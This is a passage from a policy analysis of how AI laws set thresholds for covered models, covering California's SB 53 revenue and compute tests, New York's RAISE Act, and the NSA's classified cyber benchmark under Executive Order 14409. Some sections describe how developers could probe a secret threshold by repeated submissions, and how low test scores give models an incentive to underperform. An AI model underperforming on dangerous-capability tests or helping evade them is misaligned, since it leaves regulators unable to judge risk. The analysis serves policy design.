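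New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York and California had disagreed over definitions, duties and penalties, but that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach. This fits a wider pattern described in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which found that the strictest state proposals up to June 2026 failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

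To keep up with the technology, SB 53 also requires annual recommendations for updating the law, according to Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025). This is weaker than the mechanism proposed for SB 1047, under which the Frontier Model Division could have changed the compute threshold itself. Under SB 53, the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold changes only if the legislature amends the law.

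### What the revenue test adds

The revenue test protects small companies from the heavier duties as training gets cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the processor time for a 10<sup>26</sup> run would have cost about $35 million by autumn 2026. A company with $50 million in revenue might pay for that with investors' money but struggle to maintain a large compliance department. SB 53 would require it to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but not to have a full risk framework.

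Revenue also does well on several of the tests for a legal trigger. A company knows its revenue for the previous year before it starts training a model, and outsiders can check the figure against its accounts. Leaked test questions can't inflate it, and a company is unlikely to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid publishing a framework. A company could try to put the model and the sales into separate companies, so the law also counts affiliates' revenue.

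But revenue measures a company's resources, not the danger of its models. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it has sold anything. It would then have only the basic duties, even if its model were as dangerous as a large competitor's. The threshold also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which delays the heavier duties. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not have them until January 2028, by which time it might have released several stronger models.

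The revenue test does not correct the compute threshold's errors either, because a developer has to pass the compute threshold first. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if all its models stay below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even if one of them is a distilled model with dangerous abilities. A law based on revenue alone would err in the opposite direction by treating Cognizant, a large IT services company, as a frontier developer because of its tiny ARC puzzle solver.

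### Regulating developers instead of models

Some policy writers would go further and regulate the developer as a whole. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to the two usual approaches, regulating uses and regulating models. Supporters of regulating uses want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models want to spare the many businesses that use them. The essay warns that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, and cites the EU AI Act and similar state bills as examples.

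One argument for regulating developers is that models are hard to separate from one another. A company may train a large model, distil it into several smaller ones, give them new tools and update them every few weeks. A law based on scores or compute needs a rule for which of these count as new models, but the company responsible for them stays the same.

Some risks also arise before there is a product to test. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company can use its own models to speed up its research. A duty on the developer can cover such risks. For example, SB 53 requires summaries of risks from internal use.

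However, a dangerous model can come from a small or unknown developer, and it remains dangerous after its files have spread to people the developer doesn't control. A law based on developers also needs some measure to select them, and every measure leaves someone out. Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, has drafted a statute with a test of 25 million monthly active users in the United States, averaged over a year, which resembles the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act. The test would identify developers with a wide public reach, but it could miss a company that kept its most capable model for its own research and had no outside users.

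SB 53 combines the two approaches. A model's training compute brings its developer under the law, and the developer's revenue determines how heavy the duties are. Some of those duties apply to the company's conduct as a whole.

### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

SB 53 does not use benchmark scores to decide who is covered, but capability matters when a developer has to assess its risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, *California's SB 53*, the catastrophic risks include a model that helps someone create or release a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escapes its developer's control. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses thresholds for such risks and which safeguards it applies. Ball's draft would likewise leave capability thresholds and evaluation methods to the developer's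 own policy.

This makes outdated tests easier to replace. If a biology test becomes too easy for models, the company can choose a harder one in its next yearly review, or ask its own researchers instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. The legislature doesn't need to act, and the company's legal status doesn't change. A developer also can't escape the law by lowering its model's scores, since scores don't affect coverage.

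The company does gain control over the threshold, however. Suppose one company promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on a biology test, while another sets the threshold at 95%. A model that scores 90% would need the safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies could be following their frameworks. A low score also still saves a company the cost of safeguards, so there is still an incentive for models to underperform on the test.

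The state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish its framework or for making materially false statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. For a developer that makes a false statement, the damage to its reputation may therefore matter more than the fine.

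Singer, Bateman and colleagues examine how to put such laws into practice in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. They describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave society unprotected. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, so that lawmakers have better information for later laws. In *What is California's AI safety law?*, Brookings similarly regards the law's yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop.

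The loop works only if the state can check the information it receives. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also say California still has to make good decisions about which companies to cover and how detailed those companies' frameworks should be. The law's threshold is therefore still unsettled after almost a year in force.

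The state laws may also become the basis for a national one. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and override the states' own rules. If Congress adopted that plan, California could no longer correct an outdated compute figure by itself.

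## Executive Order 14409: a classified benchmark as the trigger

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems to identify advanced models. It contains no compute figure, which makes it the clearest exception to the idea that regulators prefer compute. But developers can refuse to cooperate, so an error in the threshold should harm them less than it would in the EU or California.

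### The two steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, decides on the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own model's result.

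Second, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Early access is meant to let organisations such as critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences. Section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

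Trump rejected the 90-day period in an earlier draft. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, his adviser David Sacks argued that 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the label. That is true of models already on the market, which the NSA can test without permission, but the agency normally needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

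On paper, the benchmark is a screening trigger, but the government has other ways to stop a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026, Tech Policy Press) mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models that summer under an export control order. A developer might therefore cooperate with a voluntary review because it fears a compulsory measure.

### What became public after the August deadline

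The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of a report by Axios, adds that only developers and researchers who needed the criteria would get them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not seen details of the framework before a briefing on 4 August.

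Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to produce the key records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. There were 30 records with 60 pages in total:

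- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model

The framework is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to contain the tests. The government still withheld it, partly on national security grounds, although in August an official had described it as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or the official's description may have been imprecise.

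The dates of the emails also suggest that by 25 June, five weeks before it finished the framework, the government was already treating at least one model as covered. However, whoever wrote the index may have applied the term in hindsight. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

Later federal measures deal with other matters. Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and puts no obligations on companies, though it required a proposal for a new legal definition by late November. On the same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The companies have since promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January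 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Auditors could eventually check how companies measure dangerous abilities, but the accord is separate from the NSA's test.

### How a secret test can still leak

The tasks are secret, so they are unlikely to leak through public text. Two civilian programmes, NIST's held-out testing and DualChem, use the same defence. Kelley (2026) describes NIST's testing in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications, which Scale AI built with a federal testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy says governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

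But every test session exposes the questions to someone. Scale has tested about 30 models on DualChem, or about 18,000 answers if each model took the full set once. If Scale reached those models over the internet, the developers' servers processed the questions. The NSA could avoid this by running a copy of the model on its own isolated computers, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's files, which could put the model at greater risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

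The results can also reveal the threshold. Suppose a developer has saved 16 copies of a model at successive stages of training, from weakest to strongest, and knows that the strongest is covered. It submits the eighth copy. If the government says that copy isn't covered, the developer tries the twelfth, and so on, halving the possibilities each time. Four yes-or-no answers would identify the first covered copy, and the developer could then release the one just below it. Random variation in the scores would slow the search, but more submissions would overcome that.

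A developer learns more from a numerical score. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and a model solves 40, then solves 52 after extra training in attacks on websites. The developer now knows that such training helps with at least 12 of the secret tasks. It could use this to raise the score, or to weaken the model in that area if it wanted to avoid the label.

The order lets developers ask about models "under development" and sets no limit on how often they can ask. A limit on submissions, or an answer that gives only the label, would reduce the leak. Either would also make it harder for an honest developer to find out why the government considers its model dangerous.

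Developers might not be able to keep detailed results secret either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security was at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, a foreign government might steal the test results more easily from a company than from the NSA.

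Some of the benchmark's answers could become public without a leak. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software flaws and distribute repairs. If the benchmark includes real flaws that the NSA knows about and the public doesn't, publishing a repair for one of them reveals the solution to a task. A model trained on the repair could then solve the task without being able to find the flaw by itself. The agency would have to retire each such task once the repair was published.

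### New tasks and a moving line

Keeping the benchmark secret does not prevent models from saturating it, but the NSA's duty to "maintain" the process allows it to add harder tasks and move the threshold as models improve. It can make these changes without a vote in Congress or the months of scrutiny that a delegated act needs in the EU. This is probably the fastest mechanism to update of those examined so far, provided that the agency has the staff to write new tasks.

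On 2 December, the NSA, CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A benchmark limited to finding flaws in programs would not have measured the ability to weaken encryption, so a model with that ability could have stayed below the threshold. Outsiders don't know whether the NSA's benchmark covered cryptography in August, or covers it now.

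The order also leaves the purpose of the threshold unclear. "Advanced cyber capabilities" could mean a fixed level of danger, while "frontier" suggests the strongest models of the day. With a fixed threshold, more models would qualify each year. If 40 qualified in one year and each review took the full 30 days, the agencies would be running more than three reviews at once, on average, unless the Director raised the threshold.

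If the test became saturated, only people with access to the results would notice, including the officials responsible for the test. Outsiders would not know that the label had become meaningless.

### What developers can know before training

The order's consultation process doesn't help a company that is still planning a training run, because there is no model to examine yet. tportal reports that companies wanted to know in advance whether future models would be covered. De Mooy proposes that developers should be able to predict this before a training run ends, and that the government should publish the types of ability that lead to the label, the standard of evidence and the decision procedure.

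Knowing early whether a model meets the threshold matters less here than under the EU AI Act, because the order imposes no duties during training. A company mainly needs to know whether to set aside up to 30 days for the review, plus whatever time the trusted partners get. Large companies can learn this from officials. Semafor notes that a company without a briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part, because it would not know what it was agreeing to. A secret framework therefore favours companies with good contacts in Washington, even if officials apply the same threshold to everyone.

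De Mooy also argues that the length of the review is poorly defined. The order doesn't specify what starts the review period or what happens when it ends. She proposes a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

### Faulty tests and uneven treatment

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults because engineers could read the problems, tests and original fixes. Only a small group with security clearance can do the same for the NSA's tasks. A task might accept only one way of breaking into a system and fail a model that found another. That mistake would make a dangerous model look safe, and the model's users would have no way to trace it.

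In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the concentration of authority. She reads the order as letting the NSA Director both set the standard and make the final decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

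This would probably catch many technical mistakes without exposing the tasks. It would do less against political pressure. Although these centres would be independent of the AI companies, they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be checking their own client's test.

Uneven treatment is even harder to detect than a faulty task. Suppose two companies' models each solve 70 of 100 secret tasks. The threshold is 65 when the government tests the first model, but the Director raises it to 75 before the second is tested, so only the first is covered. The change could be a sensible update or a favour to the second company, and a company that knew only its own result couldn't tell which. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

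Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents this as a main reason for Protect Democracy's lawsuit. He argues that the administration has already used its powers to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI companies. Given that history, competitors may not accept the same administration's assurance of fairness, even though the history doesn't show that the NSA has applied its threshold unfairly.

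In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also in Tech Policy Press, Hickok (2026) lists checks that the order lacks. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Hickok also expected freedom of information requests to fail, and the October refusal has so far proved her right.

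The Commerce Department's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, used to publish assessments of AI models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the centre has stopped doing so, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its assessments could at least have prompted questions if a model did well in public tests and the NSA appeared to ignore it.

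There are strong security reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. Hickok acknowledges that publishing them would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Some tasks may also rely on unpatched flaws, which publication would reveal to attackers. The exact threshold deserves some protection too, because developers who know it can aim for a score just below it.

These reasons apply much less to the number of models the agencies have reviewed, how long the reviews took or how many models received the label. A hostile state would learn little from a statement that the NSA had reviewed 20 models and labelled six. De Mooy wants the government to publish such figures every year, and to announce promptly when a review leads to restrictions.

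The government also has a commercial argument for withholding the emails about trusted partners, because it drew the names from confidential customer lists. But it could publish the conditions for becoming a partner without naming any partners. Liu suggests that NIST write these conditions with advice from the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does.

### A public screen in front of the secret tests

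As a compromise, De Mooy suggests that the government keep its detailed tests classified but publish a compute or capability threshold so that developers know whether to expect a review. The threshold would serve as a screening trigger and change as the technology developed.

She compares this with export controls. For decades, the United States has published limits on characteristics such as encryption key length and processor performance, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. Exporters could therefore determine their obligations without knowing how the government would break a code. The Congressional Research Service makes a related comparison with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors and lasers.

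The comparison with export limits on encryption works better for compute than for benchmark scores. A manufacturer knows the length of an encryption key from the design, and two laboratories will never measure different lengths for the same key. Key length also directly affects security, because each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Developers can similarly calculate training compute from the training plan, although its link to hacking ability is much looser. A score on a public cyber test measures the danger more directly, but it lacks the certainty that makes published export limits useful.

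A public screen also limits how many dangerous models the classified test can find, because the test can't detect a model it never examines. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 10 of them have dangerous cyber skills, and the classified test detects 95% of the dangerous models it examines. If the agencies tested all 200, they would find 9.5 dangerous models on average. If they first used a public screen that selected nine of the dangerous models and 30 harmless ones, they would run only 39 tests but find about 8.6.

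The government could reduce such misses by setting two public triggers, for example 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a given score on a current cyber test, and reviewing any model that met either one. The compute trigger would still catch large models whose developers had lowered their scores, and the score trigger would catch smaller models with specialised training. Random checks of models below both thresholds would help show how many dangerous models the screen missed. De Mooy herself stresses that a screen needs other measures alongside it, including tests for dangerous abilities, checks for important changes after training and the power to update the criteria.

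Under the present order, though, developers could decline to take part even if the screen were perfect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system will have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

### How federal bills define covered models

The main federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would return to a compute threshold. It would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. De Mooy gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same figure used in the previous federal order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. In July, the Congressional Research Service still described the Act as a discussion draft, so the number could change.

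De Mooy gives the usual practical reasons for choosing compute and doesn't mention leaked or saturated benchmarks. Those reasons matter more for a bill with binding duties than for an order companies can decline to follow.

The draft Act and the order could cover quite different models. A system trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and then trained intensively on hacking would fall below the Act's threshold, but the NSA might label it a covered frontier model. A system trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that was poor at hacking would exceed the Act's threshold, but the NSA might not label it a covered frontier model. This difference is reasonable if the Act is meant to address general risks and the order only cyberattacks, but the Act's compute threshold would then be a poor way to choose which models the NSA should test.

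Other bills use different triggers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. As De Mooy describes it, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. An incident trigger can't saturate as a test can, but it takes effect only after a model has caused a serious problem.
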